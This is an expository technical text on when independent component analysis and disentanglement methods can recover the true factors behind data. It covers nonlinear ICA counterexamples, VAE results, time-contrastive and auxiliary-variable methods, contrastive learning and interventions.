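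Gaussian embeddings are less of a concern for text. In all seven languages that Yamagiwa and colleagues tested, every ICA axis had positive excess kurtosis, with averages from 16 for Chinese to 130 for English. With too little data, a search through many directions can find some that look non-Gaussian by chance, but 50,000 words are plenty for 300 dimensions. The concern is greater for some image generators, because their training pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution.

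If there are more concepts than dimensions, no linear map can separate them all, just as no linear probe could pick out the third of three concepts in a two-dimensional activation. ICA can return at most 768 components for GPT-2 Small, while public SAEs have tens of thousands. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that sparse coding, the older method behind SAEs, is very similar to ICA but allows noise and more components than dimensions. Its users then rely on sparsity to separate the concepts.

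A circular concept violates the independence assumption even when it is unrelated to every other concept. Suppose the weekdays lie evenly spaced on a circle and are equally common. The coordinates cos *θ* and sin *θ* are uncorrelated but not independent, because cos²*θ* + sin²*θ* = 1. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are these coordinates rescaled to variance 1, the average of *S*₁²*S*₂² is 0.5, whereas independence would give 1. The excess kurtosis is −1.5 along every direction in the plane, so a search based on kurtosis cannot single out any pair of axes. This is harmless for a circle, but the output lists the two coordinates as separate components, and the user has to notice that they belong together.

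The measure used by Oyama and colleagues could help here, since 0.5 is well below 1. But if only one text in a hundred mentions a weekday and both coordinates are zero in the other texts, the average rises to 50. A high value could then mean either a circle or two related concepts, such as dishes and beer.

### Separating dependent concepts in images

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, replace the independence assumption with one about how factors affect an image. They still assume that the embedding is an invertible matrix times the factors. They also assume that the encoder is *faithful*, meaning its output doesn't change when the image changes in ways that no factor could have caused.

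Their first method, *disjoint mechanism analysis* (DMA), applies if a small change in one factor affects different pixels from a small change in any other. For each candidate concept, the researchers compute how strongly it responds to each pixel. A concept that matches a single factor responds only to the pixels which that factor changes, while a mixture of two factors responds to both sets. They therefore look for a matrix *M* that minimises

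‖*RR*ᵀ − *I*‖², averaged over images,

where each row of *R* contains the absolute responses of one concept to all pixels, rescaled to length one. The loss is zero when no two concepts respond to the same pixel. Leemann and colleagues prove that *M* then recovers the factors up to order and scale, however dependent or Gaussian they are.

The ball's position and colour do not meet this condition, because moving the ball and recolouring it both change the pixels at its edge. They roughly meet the condition for the second method, *independent mechanism analysis* (IMA), which requires only that the two patterns of change be perpendicular. Moving the ball right makes the pixels at its right edge more like the ball and those at its left edge less like it, whereas recolouring changes both edges in the same way. The products of the two changes therefore cancel when summed over the pixels. IMA also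 requires that the relative strength of the factors' effects differ between at least two images. Otherwise it could not distinguish dividing the sky into left and right from dividing it into upper and lower.

On artificial images, each method recovered the factors much better when its assumption held, as the theory predicted. The DCI score measures recovery and is 1 if each discovered concept predicts exactly one factor and vice versa. On images of four separate bars, DMA scored 1.00 and IMA 0.24. On images of one bar that changed its colour, width and vertical position, IMA scored 1.00 and DMA 0.26.

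One experiment correlated pairs of factors in Shapes3D, a standard set of rendered scenes with six factors, and used the scenes to train four types of autoencoder. In the table, a smaller *s* means a stronger correlation between two factors. DMA scored best in 11 of 12 cases, but the gains were often small and its scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. A further experiment used the same scenes to train an image classifier.

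| Correlation | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| *s* = 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| *s* = 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| *s* = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

ICA was by far the best method when the factors were independent, but its score fell by more than half when two of them became correlated. In the other rows, DMA scored slightly higher than the other three methods. It avoided such a large drop but did not come close to recovering the factors fully.

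The team also applied DMA to a classifier of bird photographs and found interpretable concepts, including one that ran from black birds to white ones. The true factors in these photographs are unknown, so the result is only suggestive. The method would be hard to use on text, because words don't change by small amounts as pixels do, and concepts such as tense and sentiment can affect the same word.

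Leemann and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall on Shapes3D to factors that the networks encoded nonlinearly. Neither ICA nor their own methods can correct for this, because each produces a single linear map. A nonlinear map would remove that limit, but independence alone would then not be enough to determine the factors.

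## Why independence alone cannot undo a nonlinear mixture

Linear ICA can recover the factors by searching for independent outputs because, with at most one Gaussian factor, no matrix can mix the factors and still give independent outputs. Nonlinear ICA keeps the independent factors *s* but allows any smooth, invertible mixing function:

*x* = *g*(*s*).

Each sample of *x* comes from its own independent draw of *s*, and *x* has as many coordinates as *s*. A picture of the ball has 12,288 numbers but only two factors. All the pictures lie on a two-dimensional sheet, however, so two coordinates on the sheet can serve as *x*.

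*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) distinguishes finding a map that makes the outputs independent from recovering the factors that generated the data. These goals coincide in the linear case. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that the first goal always has infinitely many solutions if *g* is unrestricted. Some of these solutions are harmless because they only transform each factor separately, but others mix the factors and still produce independent outputs.

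### Making any two variables independent

Darmois published a way to construct such solutions in 1952. For two observed variables, the outputs are

*y*₁ = P(*X*₁ ≤ *x*₁),
*y*₂ = P(*X*₂ ≤ *x*₂ | *X*₁ = *x*₁).

The first output, *y*₁, is the percentile of *x*₁, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second, *y*₂, is the percentile of *x*₂ among samples that have the same *x*₁. Percentiles of a continuous variable are uniformly distributed, since a tenth of the samples fall in the lowest tenth, and so on. So *y*₂ has the same uniform distribution at every value of *x*₁, which makes it independent of *x*₁ and therefore of *y*₁.

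Suppose that the ball's position *p* and colour *c* are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that we observe *x*₁ = *p* + *c* and *x*₂ = *p*. Linear ICA could solve this problem. The Darmois construction instead gives

*y*₁ = (*p* + *c*)²/2 and *y*₂ = *p*/(*p* + *c*) if *p* + *c* ≤ 1,
*y*₁ = 1 − (2 − *p* − *c*)²/2 and *y*₂ = (1 − *c*)/(2 − *p* − *c*) otherwise.

These outputs are independent and uniform, like *p* and *c*, but each output depends on both position and colour. For example, a ball at position 0.2 with colour 0.6 and a ball at position 0.1 with colour 0.3 both have *y*₂ = 0.25.

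With more variables, each output is the percentile of one variable given all the earlier ones. The first output is always a rescaled *x*₁, so whichever measurement comes first counts as a factor. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, call this conclusion "absurd". Putting another variable first or transforming the data beforehand gives a different solution. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that almost any function of the data could therefore pass as a factor. Knowing the exact distribution of each true factor wouldn't help either, because a one-variable transformation can give each output any distribution.

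The construction also doesn't assume that the true factors are independent, so it produces independent outputs even when the factors are dependent, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. In linear ICA, dependence between the outputs is a warning sign, as with the axes for dishes and beer in word embeddings. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can always remove this dependence, so independent outputs are not evidence that the data had independent factors.

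### Rotating by an angle that depends on the radius

The 2001 textbook gives a rough count, based on work by Lin, of the unknowns that remain. Near any one point, a smooth *g* is approximately a matrix, and independence leaves *n*(*n* − 1)/2 unknowns in it. When the mixing is linear, the matrix is the same everywhere, so a second point can supply the missing equations. In a nonlinear mixture, the second point has a different matrix with its own unknowns. With two factors, each point has one unknown, which we can think of as a rotation angle that varies from point to point.

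Suppose that *s*₁ and *s*₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1. Let *m* rotate each point around the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance *r* from the origin:

*m*(*s*) = (*s*₁cos *r* − *s*₂sin *r*, *s*₁sin *r* + *s*₂cos *r*).

The point (1, 0) moves to about (0.54, 0.84), and (2, 0) moves to about (−0.83, 1.82). Both points had the same value of the second factor, but they now differ in both coordinates. The half-line from the origin through both points becomes a spiral.

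The map *m* leaves the joint distribution unchanged because it rotates each circle around the origin, the Gaussian density is constant on each circle, and the map preserves area. The coordinates of *m*(*s*) are therefore still independent Gaussians. If *g* produces the data from *s*, then *g*∘*m*⁻¹ produces the same data from *m*(*s*), so no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations. The rotation angle could be any other smooth function of *r*, which gives infinitely many alternatives.

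The same trick works for any independent factors with continuous distributions:

1. Convert each factor to a Gaussian variable, *z*ᵢ = Φ⁻¹(*F*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ)), where *F*ᵢ gives the factor's percentile and Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile to the matching value of a standard Gaussian.
2. Apply *m* to *z*.
3. Convert each coordinate back with *F*ᵢ⁻¹(Φ(·)), which restores the original distributions.

Gresele and colleagues use the same steps with one fixed rotation in place of *m*. Even a fixed rotation mixes non-Gaussian factors nonlinearly, because the conversions are nonlinear. Linear ICA can separate non-Gaussian factors because they break the rotational symmetry, but step 1 restores that symmetry, so non-Gaussianity does not help here.

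The table applies both constructions to the ball, with *p* and *c* uniform between 0 and 1. All three columns describe pairs of independent, uniform variables.

| True position and colour | Darmois outputs from *p* + *c* and *p* | Outputs after the radius-dependent rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.80 |
| 0.977, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.97 |
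| 0.50, 0.84 | 0.78, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.71 |

Moving the ball from 0.84 to 0.977 without recolouring it lowers the first rotated output from 0.71 to 0.20. Someone who read that output as the ball's position would think the ball had moved far to the left.

A false solution can also be wrong in only one region. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) describes such a solution for uniform factors. It rotates the points inside a small disc by an angle that falls to zero at the edge, and leaves all other points where they were. Even if someone labelled every picture outside the disc with its true position and colour, independence would not determine the factors inside it.

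### The same problem in disentanglement

Machine learning researchers met this problem when seeking *disentangled representations*, in which each coordinate, or small block of coordinates, represents one factor. Many methods tried to learn such representations by making the coordinates independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general. They showed that for two or more factors with any joint density of the form *p*(*z*₁)*p*(*z*₂)…*p*(*z*_d), there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* such that *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, but every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every coordinate of *z* almost everywhere.

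Suppose a method finds a representation perfectly disentangled with respect to *z*. Another generative model, whose factors are *f*(*z*), produces the same data. The representation is completely entangled with respect to those factors, because changing any one of them generally changes all of the representation's coordinates. A method that uses only the data would return the same representation in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is consistent with the 1999 result and describe its main novelty as the explicit construction of completely entangled factors.

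The theorem shows that recovery of the true factors can't be guaranteed when the samples are independent draws from one distribution and the method assumes nothing about the mixing or the factors beyond independence. A given method may still succeed on a given dataset. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure the theorem doesn't account for, and that a model may naturally converge on the true factors instead of one of the alternatives. Further assumptions can restore the guarantee, either by using extra data such as time or labels or by restricting the mixing function. Without them, the same ambiguity applies to unrestricted nonlinear ICA on a trained network's embeddings, because the argument doesn't depend on where *x* comes from.

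The theorem also does not cover factors without a density, such as yes-or-no concepts. Independence still leaves some of these ambiguous. If two factors are independent fair coin flips, the first flip and whether the two flips match are also independent fair coin flips. But if the chances of heads are 0.7 and 0.6, independence alone is enough to recover the factors, apart from their order and labels. The four possible outcomes then have different probabilities, and no other way of arranging them gives two independent yes-or-no factors.

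### What 12,000 models showed

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time worked in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. For each method they tried six strengths of regularisation, with 50 random seeds per setting, and they scored the results on six measures of disentanglement.

All six methods were versions of the *variational autoencoder* (VAE). In a VAE, an encoder network turns a picture into a mean and a variance for each hidden coordinate. A decoder then reconstructs the picture from a random sample with those means and variances. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pulls the hidden coordinates towards independent Gaussians with variance 1. The best-known variant, the β-VAE, multiplies this penalty by a number *β*.

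On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting with a lucky seed could therefore score higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. The researchers fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might have done better with more tuning.

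A user without labels would also have had trouble choosing a good model. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not consistently track disentanglement. The researchers then chose settings on one dataset where the factors were known and tried them on another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, or 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement changed too. Even when only the random seed changed, the figure was 80.7%.

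These results are strong evidence that the methods were unreliable, but they aren't a clean test of independence as a criterion. Stronger regularisation usually made the sampled coordinates less correlated, as intended. But people normally use the encoder's means as the representation, and the means generally became more correlated in all but one of the methods compared.

### Why variational autoencoders often seemed to work

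Some of the models did separate the factors well, which is surprising if the training objective doesn't favour them. The problem is worse for VAEs than the general theorem suggests, because their hidden coordinates are meant to be Gaussian, so an ordinary rotation can mix them while keeping them independent. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) called it "currently unknown" why the coordinates line up with factors that people recognise.

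*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traces the alignment to a computational shortcut in VAEs. The encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate, because separate variances are easier to compute than a full covariance matrix. Under this restriction, some rotations of the hidden space give a better objective value than others. With a full covariance matrix, rotating the space and adjusting the encoder and decoder to match would leave the objective unchanged.

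In their example, a linear decoder turns two hidden coordinates *u* and *v* into three outputs:

(4*u* + *v*, −3*u* + *v*, 5*u* − *v*).

If the noise in *u* and *v* has variances *σ*ᵤ² and *σ*ᵥ², it adds 50*σ*ᵤ² + 3*σ*ᵥ² to the expected squared reconstruction error. The coefficients are the squared lengths of the decoder's columns, (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The VAE could shrink this error by reducing both variances, but that would increase the penalty. For a fixed penalty, the product *σ*ᵤ*σ*ᵥ is roughly fixed. If the product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5, which occurs when *u* has much less noise than *v*.

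After a rotation of the hidden space by 45 degrees, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 52.4. Training the VAE therefore favors the original coordinates over these rotated ones, because in the original coordinates one coordinate matters much more than the other. The best rotation makes the columns exactly perpendicular, which in this example lowers the error to about 23.2, slightly below its value in the original coordinates.

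For a nonlinear decoder, each corresponding column is the change in the picture caused by a small change in one hidden coordinate. Rolínek and colleagues proved, for a simplified version of the training loss, that minimising the error from the noise makes these columns perpendicular at every point, so a VAE behaves locally like PCA.

To test this explanation, they gave the β-VAE a full covariance matrix, which restores the rotational symmetry. The average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12 on dSprites, a standard set of simple shapes, and from 0.99 to 0.71 on artificial data with linear mixing. Scores varied a lot between runs, but we would expect this drop if the restriction on the noise caused much of the β-VAE's success.

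Learning latents with perpendicular effects helps recover the true factors only if their effects are perpendicular too. Moving and recolouring the ball have roughly perpendicular effects on the pixels, so a VAE has some chance of separating the two. As with PCA, the factors must also differ in how much variance they cause. If two factors have perpendicular effects of equal size, any rotation of them also has perpendicular effects, and nothing in the VAE's training favours the true factors over the rotated ones.

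Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) found in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that the standard datasets happened to suit VAE-based methods. They altered each image slightly, preserving the factors but disturbing the pattern of variance that had helped these methods. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method not based on VAEs did as well as before. The earlier successes had depended on how much each factor changed the pixels, which is unrelated to whether the factors are independent.

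## Recovering factors with time, labels or paired examples

Rotating two independent Gaussian factors by an angle that depends on the radius mixes them but keeps the outputs independent, as long as the factors have equal variances. Suppose the data comes from two periods, and the first factor has half as much variance in the second period. The density in that period is constant on ellipses instead of circles, so the same rotation makes the outputs dependent. Some other false solution would fit the second period alone, but the mixing function is the same in both periods, so a false solution has to fit both.

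The period is an example of an *auxiliary variable*, an observed quantity *u* that changes the distribution of the factors. The theory assumes that the factors are independent at each value of *u*:

log *p*(*s* | *u*) = *q*₁(*s*₁, *u*) + … + *q*ₙ(*s*ₙ, *u*).

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that each segment of a time series adds its own independence constraints, so ten segments impose about ten times as many constraints as one on the same unknown mixing function. A series whose distribution never changes can also help. If the ball's position and colour are independent over time, its position now must be independent of its colour now and in every earlier frame.

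The factors can still be dependent in the data as a whole. If position and colour both vary widely in some parts of a video and barely in others, an extreme position makes an extreme colour more likely, even though the two are independent within each part.

### A proof for known segments

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, gave a proof for time series that divide into known segments. In its simplest form, factor *i* has the following log density in segment *u*:

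log *p*ᵤ(*s*ᵢ) = *λ*ᵤᵢ *q*(*s*ᵢ) − log *Z*ᵤᵢ.

The function *q* is the same in every segment, *λ*ᵤᵢ changes between segments, and *Z*ᵤᵢ makes the density integrate to one. For a Gaussian with mean zero, *q*(*s*) is −*s*²/2 and *λ*ᵤᵢ is the *precision*, or one divided by the variance.

The first step is to write the log density of the data *x* = *g*(*s*):

log *p*ᵤ(*x*) = Σ *λ*ᵤᵢ *q*(*s*ᵢ) + log |det *J*(*x*)| − log *Z*ᵤ.

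Here *s*ᵢ is the value of factor *i* that produced *x*, and *J* is the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) of the inverse of *g*. Its determinant accounts for how *g* stretches some regions of space and compresses others. The determinant term is hard to handle because *g* is unknown.

The second step is to subtract the same expression for a reference segment, say segment 1. The mixing function doesn't change between segments, so the Jacobian term cancels:

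log *p*ᵤ(*x*) − log *p*₁(*x*) = Σ (*λ*ᵤᵢ − *λ*₁ᵢ) *q*(*s*ᵢ) + constant.

The left-hand side depends only on the distribution of the data, and the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the unknown values *q*(*s*₁), …, *q*(*s*ₙ), no matter how nonlinear *g* is.

The last step is to solve these equations, one for each segment after the first. They have a unique solution if the matrix of differences *λ*ᵤᵢ − *λ*₁ᵢ has rank *n*, which requires at least *n* + 1 segments. The table shows the calculation for two Gaussian factors and two possible sets of precisions, omitting the constants.

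| Segment | Precisions, case A | log *p*ᵤ − log *p*₁ | Precisions, case B | log *p*ᵤ − log *p*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | reference | (1, 1) | reference |
| 2 | (2, 1) | −*s*₁²/2 | (2, 2) | −(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | −*s*₂² | (3, 3) | −(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) |

In case A, the differences in precision are (1, 0) and (0, 2). They form a matrix of rank two, so the equations determine both squares. In case B, the differences are (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the second equation repeats the first, and the equations determine the radius but not the angle. The radius-dependent rotation preserves the distribution in all three segments of case B, so it remains a false solution that fits the data. Adding a segment with precisions (4, 4) would not help, because the factors have to change in different ways.

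Case A is unusually convenient because each segment changes only one factor. With precisions (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2) instead, the two log ratios would be −(*s*₁² + 2*s*₂²)/2 and −(2*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2. Someone who doesn't know the precisions cannot undo this mixture by algebra, so the proof alone recovers the squares only up to an invertible linear map. Linear ICA can then separate the squares if they are independent. They are also non-Gaussian, because −*s*²/2 never exceeds zero and a Gaussian variable has no upper limit.

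Even then the result is *s*₁² and *s*₂², so factor values of 0.5 and −0.5 look the same. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved that the signs are recoverable in principle, because the points with *s*₁ = 0 form a surface that divides the data space in two, and *s*₁ has the same sign everywhere on each side. They concede that finding this surface may be very difficult in practice.

### Four training methods

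The first method, *time-contrastive learning* (TCL), estimates the log ratios by training an ordinary classifier:

1. Cut the time series into segments and label every data point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a network to predict the label, using a linear classifier on top of its last hidden layer.
3. Discard the classifier and apply linear ICA to the last hidden layer.

If the segments have equal length, the best possible classifier's score for segment *u*, relative to segment 1, is log *p*ᵤ(*x*) − log *p*₁(*x*). The classifier computes this score as a weighted sum of the hidden layer's entries plus a constant. The score is also a weighted sum of the values *q*(*s*ᵢ), so the hidden layer is an invertible linear map of those values when it has *n* entries and the rank condition holds. Step 3 then separates the values.

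TCL does not work if the distribution never changes. *Permutation-contrastive learning* (PCL), which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (2017), relies on the dependence between neighbouring time points instead. It trains a network to distinguish real pairs (*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − 1)) from false pairs (*x*(*t*), *x*(*t**)), where *t** is a random time. To do this, the network must capture how each factor's present value depends on its past. PCL recovers the factors separately, up to a one-variable transformation of each, even if they all have the same distribution. However, the dependence on the past must differ enough from that of a Gaussian process. For Gaussian factors, PCL generally undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing.

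Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended the same idea to any auxiliary variable. The network receives real pairs (*x*, *u*) and pairs (*x*, *u**) in which *u** comes from another data point, and it learns to distinguish them with a score of the form

*r*(*x*, *u*) = *ψ*₁(*f*₁(*x*), *u*) + … + *ψ*ₙ(*f*ₙ(*x*), *u*).

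Each feature *f*ᵢ interacts separately with the auxiliary variable *u*, matching the assumption that the factors are independent given *u*. This variable can be the time, the previous data point, the location of an image patch, an accompanying sound or text, or a class label. Later work extended the class-label case to ordinary classifiers.

Not every *u* works, because the factors must be independent given *u*. If *u* is the sum of the ball's position and colour, computed from the picture, then at any fixed *u* the position determines the colour.

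The theorem for this method guarantees recovery of each factor up to an invertible one-variable transformation, which is better than recovering squares, but it assumes an invertible network and a stronger condition on variability. There must be 2*n* + 1 values of *u* across which the slopes and curvatures of the factors' log densities change in 2*n* linearly independent ways. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that distributions with only one changing parameter, such as the Gaussians in the table, never meet this condition. For those distributions, the method is again guaranteed to recover only a linear mixture of the values *q*(*s*ᵢ).

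These counts would be hard to meet for a language model's embeddings. If a 768-dimensional embedding had 768 factors, the proof for TCL would need at least 769 segments, and the stronger theorem would need at least 1,537 values of *u*. The factors would also have to change in sufficiently different ways across those segments or values.

The *identifiable variational autoencoder* (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues fits a full model of the data instead of training a classifier. It pulls the hidden coordinates towards a distribution whose parameters depend on *u*, instead of towards a fixed distribution. Another network or a look-up table supplies these parameters, and the encoder also receives *u*. The model allows noise in the data and fewer factors than observed variables.

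With one parameter per factor, the basic theorem again recovers a function of each factor up to an invertible linear map and needs *n* + 1 values of *u*. Further theorems remove the linear map in most cases, even if the factors are not independent in the data as a whole. The main exception is when the factors are Gaussian and only their means change. Suppose there are two such factors, each with variance 1 in every segment. Rotating the factors and their means by the same angle gives another pair of independent Gaussians in every segment, so the rotation cannot be detected from any number of segments.

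Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their result also covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations did suggest that recovery was possible in this case. The theorem would not apply to a model of the words in a text, which are discrete, but activations are continuous.

### Simulations, limited data and brain recordings

The methods work well in simulations that satisfy their assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues generated five Gaussian factors in 40 segments of 1,000 points each and mixed them with a neural network. The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two VAE variants designed for disentanglement failed. In tests with 10 to 50 segments, TCL did nearly as well as the iVAE.

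Hyvärinen and Morioka tested time-contrastive learning (TCL) on 20 factors, with 512 points per segment. TCL recovered the factors reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while linear ICA, an autoencoder and an older nonlinear method did not. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more layers in the mixing network.

TCL can also fail because the classification task is too easy, so high accuracy on that task does not show that TCL has recovered the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues constructed data in which the mean of one observed variable changed so much between segments that the classifier could identify the segment from that variable alone, without unmixing the data. It reached high accuracy, but TCL did not recover the factors. The iVAE did, because it has to fit the whole distribution of the data.

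All the theorems assume unlimited data. With a limited sample, even a full-rank matrix can give very inaccurate estimates. Suppose the precisions are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3.1). The matrix of differences has rank two, so the squares are recoverable. But solving for *s*₂² multiplies the first log ratio by 40 and the second by 20, so an error of 0.01 shifts *s*₂² by 0.4 if it is in the first ratio and by 0.2 if it is in the second. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) analyses generalised contrastive learning with a finite number of samples.

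Hyvärinen and Morioka tested TCL on real data from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They trained it on 306-channel recordings from nine volunteers at rest, divided into 12.5-second segments. They then used the learned features to predict, in separate sessions, whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling something, or resting, a task with a chance accuracy of 25%. TCL features gave consistently higher accuracy than features from the other methods, and networks with three or four layers did better than a linear one.

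This is good evidence that the features are useful and that a nonlinear map helps, but weak evidence of recovery, because nobody knows the true factors behind the recordings. Hyvärinen and Morioka also note that the final rotation by linear ICA cannot affect the classifier's accuracy, so the test would give the same result if the features were still mixed.

Khemakhem and colleagues compared the iVAE with TCL on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data from the hippocampus and tried to infer which regions influence which. Suppose activity in region 1 is *x*₁ = *f*₁(*n*₁) and influences activity in region 2, *x*₂ = *f*₂(*x*₁, *n*₂). If the disturbances *n*₁ and *n*₂ are independent, they are the factors of a nonlinear ICA model. After recovering them, one can infer the direction of influence by testing for independence, because the cause *x*₁ is independent of *n*₂, while the effect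 *x*₂ depends on both disturbances.

The iVAE found two anatomically impossible connections, but both matched indirect effects through other regions. TCL's impossible connections had no such explanation. Anatomy is a better check than classification accuracy, because a wrong unmixing is likely to produce some impossible connections. But with only two such errors to examine, the comparison is weak evidence that the iVAE is better.

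### Pairs in which only some factors change

Another source of information is a pair of examples that share some of their factors, such as two nearby frames of a video. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the factors are independent, and that the second image shares some of the first image's factors while the other *k* are redrawn at random. Nobody has to label which factors changed. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had already analysed what can be guaranteed when learning from pairs, including matched pairs and pairs with a known ranking. Its result for matched pairs required knowing how the images in each pair were related.

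Locatello and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered up to their order and a one-variable transformation of each. Their theorem requires *k* to be known and constant. It also requires that each factor have a nonzero chance of being the only one unchanged in both of two randomly chosen pairs. The pairs could not satisfy this condition if, for example, the ball's position and size always changed together.

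Pairs in which exactly one factor changes rule out the mixed code (2*p* + *c*, *p* + 2*c*) for position and colour. Moving the ball without recolouring it changes both coordinates of this code, but a model that fits the pairs must represent each one as a change in a single coordinate. The same argument excludes the radius-dependent rotation.

In practice *k* is unknown and varies, so the researchers modified the β-VAE as follows:

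1. Encode both images, which gives a distribution for each hidden coordinate in each image.
2. Measure how much the two distributions differ for each coordinate.
3. Treat a coordinate as unchanged if its difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences.
4. Average the two distributions for each unchanged coordinate, then decode both images.

The averaging gives both images the same value for each unchanged coordinate, so the remaining coordinates must account for the difference between them. The rule in step 3 fails if all the factors change at once, and it has no general proof. The team trained more than 15,000 models on five datasets, including photographs of a real robot arm, and reported that the method reliably learned disentangled representations. The team also chose among the trained models without labels, which had not worked reliably for VAEs trained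 on single images.

### Contrastive learning and augmented images

Ordinary contrastive learning also uses pairs, but it doesn't count how many factors changed. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues assumes that every factor may change a little. In its main version, the vector of factors *s* lies on a sphere of radius 1, with all points equally likely, and its partner *s̃* has a density proportional to exp(*κ* *s*·*s̃*). Partners therefore tend to be close together, and more so when *κ* is large. The proof has three steps:

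1. As the number of unrelated examples in the loss grows, minimising the loss becomes equivalent to fitting the distribution of partners with a model proportional to exp(*h*(*s*)·*h*(*s̃*)/*τ*), where *h* maps factors to embeddings and *τ* is a fixed setting of the loss.
2. The best fit makes the two distributions equal, so *h*(*s*)·*h*(*s̃*) = *τκ* *s*·*s̃* for every pair of points.
3. A map that preserves all inner products up to a constant also preserves all angles, so *h* is a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a change of scale.

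The network has then undone the nonlinear mixing function, but a rotation can still mix the factors. A second theorem covers factors that are uniform on a convex region, such as a rectangle of positions and colours. If the density of partners falls exponentially with some distance, and the loss uses the same distance, the network recovers the factors up to a linear map and an offset. For one family of distributions without rotational symmetry, only the order and signs of the factors remain unknown.

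The form of the loss thus contains an assumption about how the factors change within a pair, and real data is unlikely to match that assumption exactly. Zimmermann and colleagues report that *h* remained nearly linear in experiments with a severe mismatch, which is encouraging, though the theorem doesn't explain this result.

Image models usually get their pairs from *data augmentation*, which crops, flips or recolours the same photograph. These operations leave some properties completely unchanged, contrary to the assumption of Zimmermann and colleagues. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the factors into *content*, which never changes within a pair, and *style*, which may change. The factors need not be independent, so content factors may depend on one another and may influence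 style.

Under these assumptions, contrastive learning recovers the content as a block, up to an arbitrary invertible map. The embedding contains all the content and none of the style. If the augmentation only recolours the ball, colour is style and is lost. If position is the only content, the method recovers it up to a change of scale, possibly nonlinear. If position and size are both content, the embedding can mix them in any invertible way, including the radius-dependent rotation.

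The chosen augmentations determine what counts as content. If cropping also moves the ball within the frame, its position counts as style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered objects with causally related factors, to study which properties common augmentations preserve. Their simulations with dependent factors agreed with the theory. Recovery is weaker without the independence assumption, but dropping it may be worthwhile for concepts that are rarely independent in practice.

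A pair can also be two recordings of different kinds. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) studies the case where two different mixing functions act on the same factors, apart from some random disturbance. The second recording serves as the auxiliary variable for the first.

### Interventions on related factors

Factors that influence one another violate the assumption of independence given *u*, but interventions can still separate them. Suppose the ball's position *p* is Gaussian with variance 1 and its colour is *c* = *p* + *ε*, where *ε* is independent noise with the same distribution. The joint density is the density of *p* times the conditional density of *c* given *p*. An intervention replaces one of these two densities and leaves the other unchanged.

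If the intervention halves the variance of the position, subtracting the original log density from the new one cancels both the Jacobian and the rule for the colour. The difference is −*p*²/2 plus a constant, which depends only on position. If the intervention instead draws the colour at random, ignoring position, the difference is *p*²/2 − *pc* plus a constant, which depends on both factors. Comparing data from before and after an intervention can therefore isolate a cause, and whether the difference depends on one factor or both gives some evidence of which factor influences the other.

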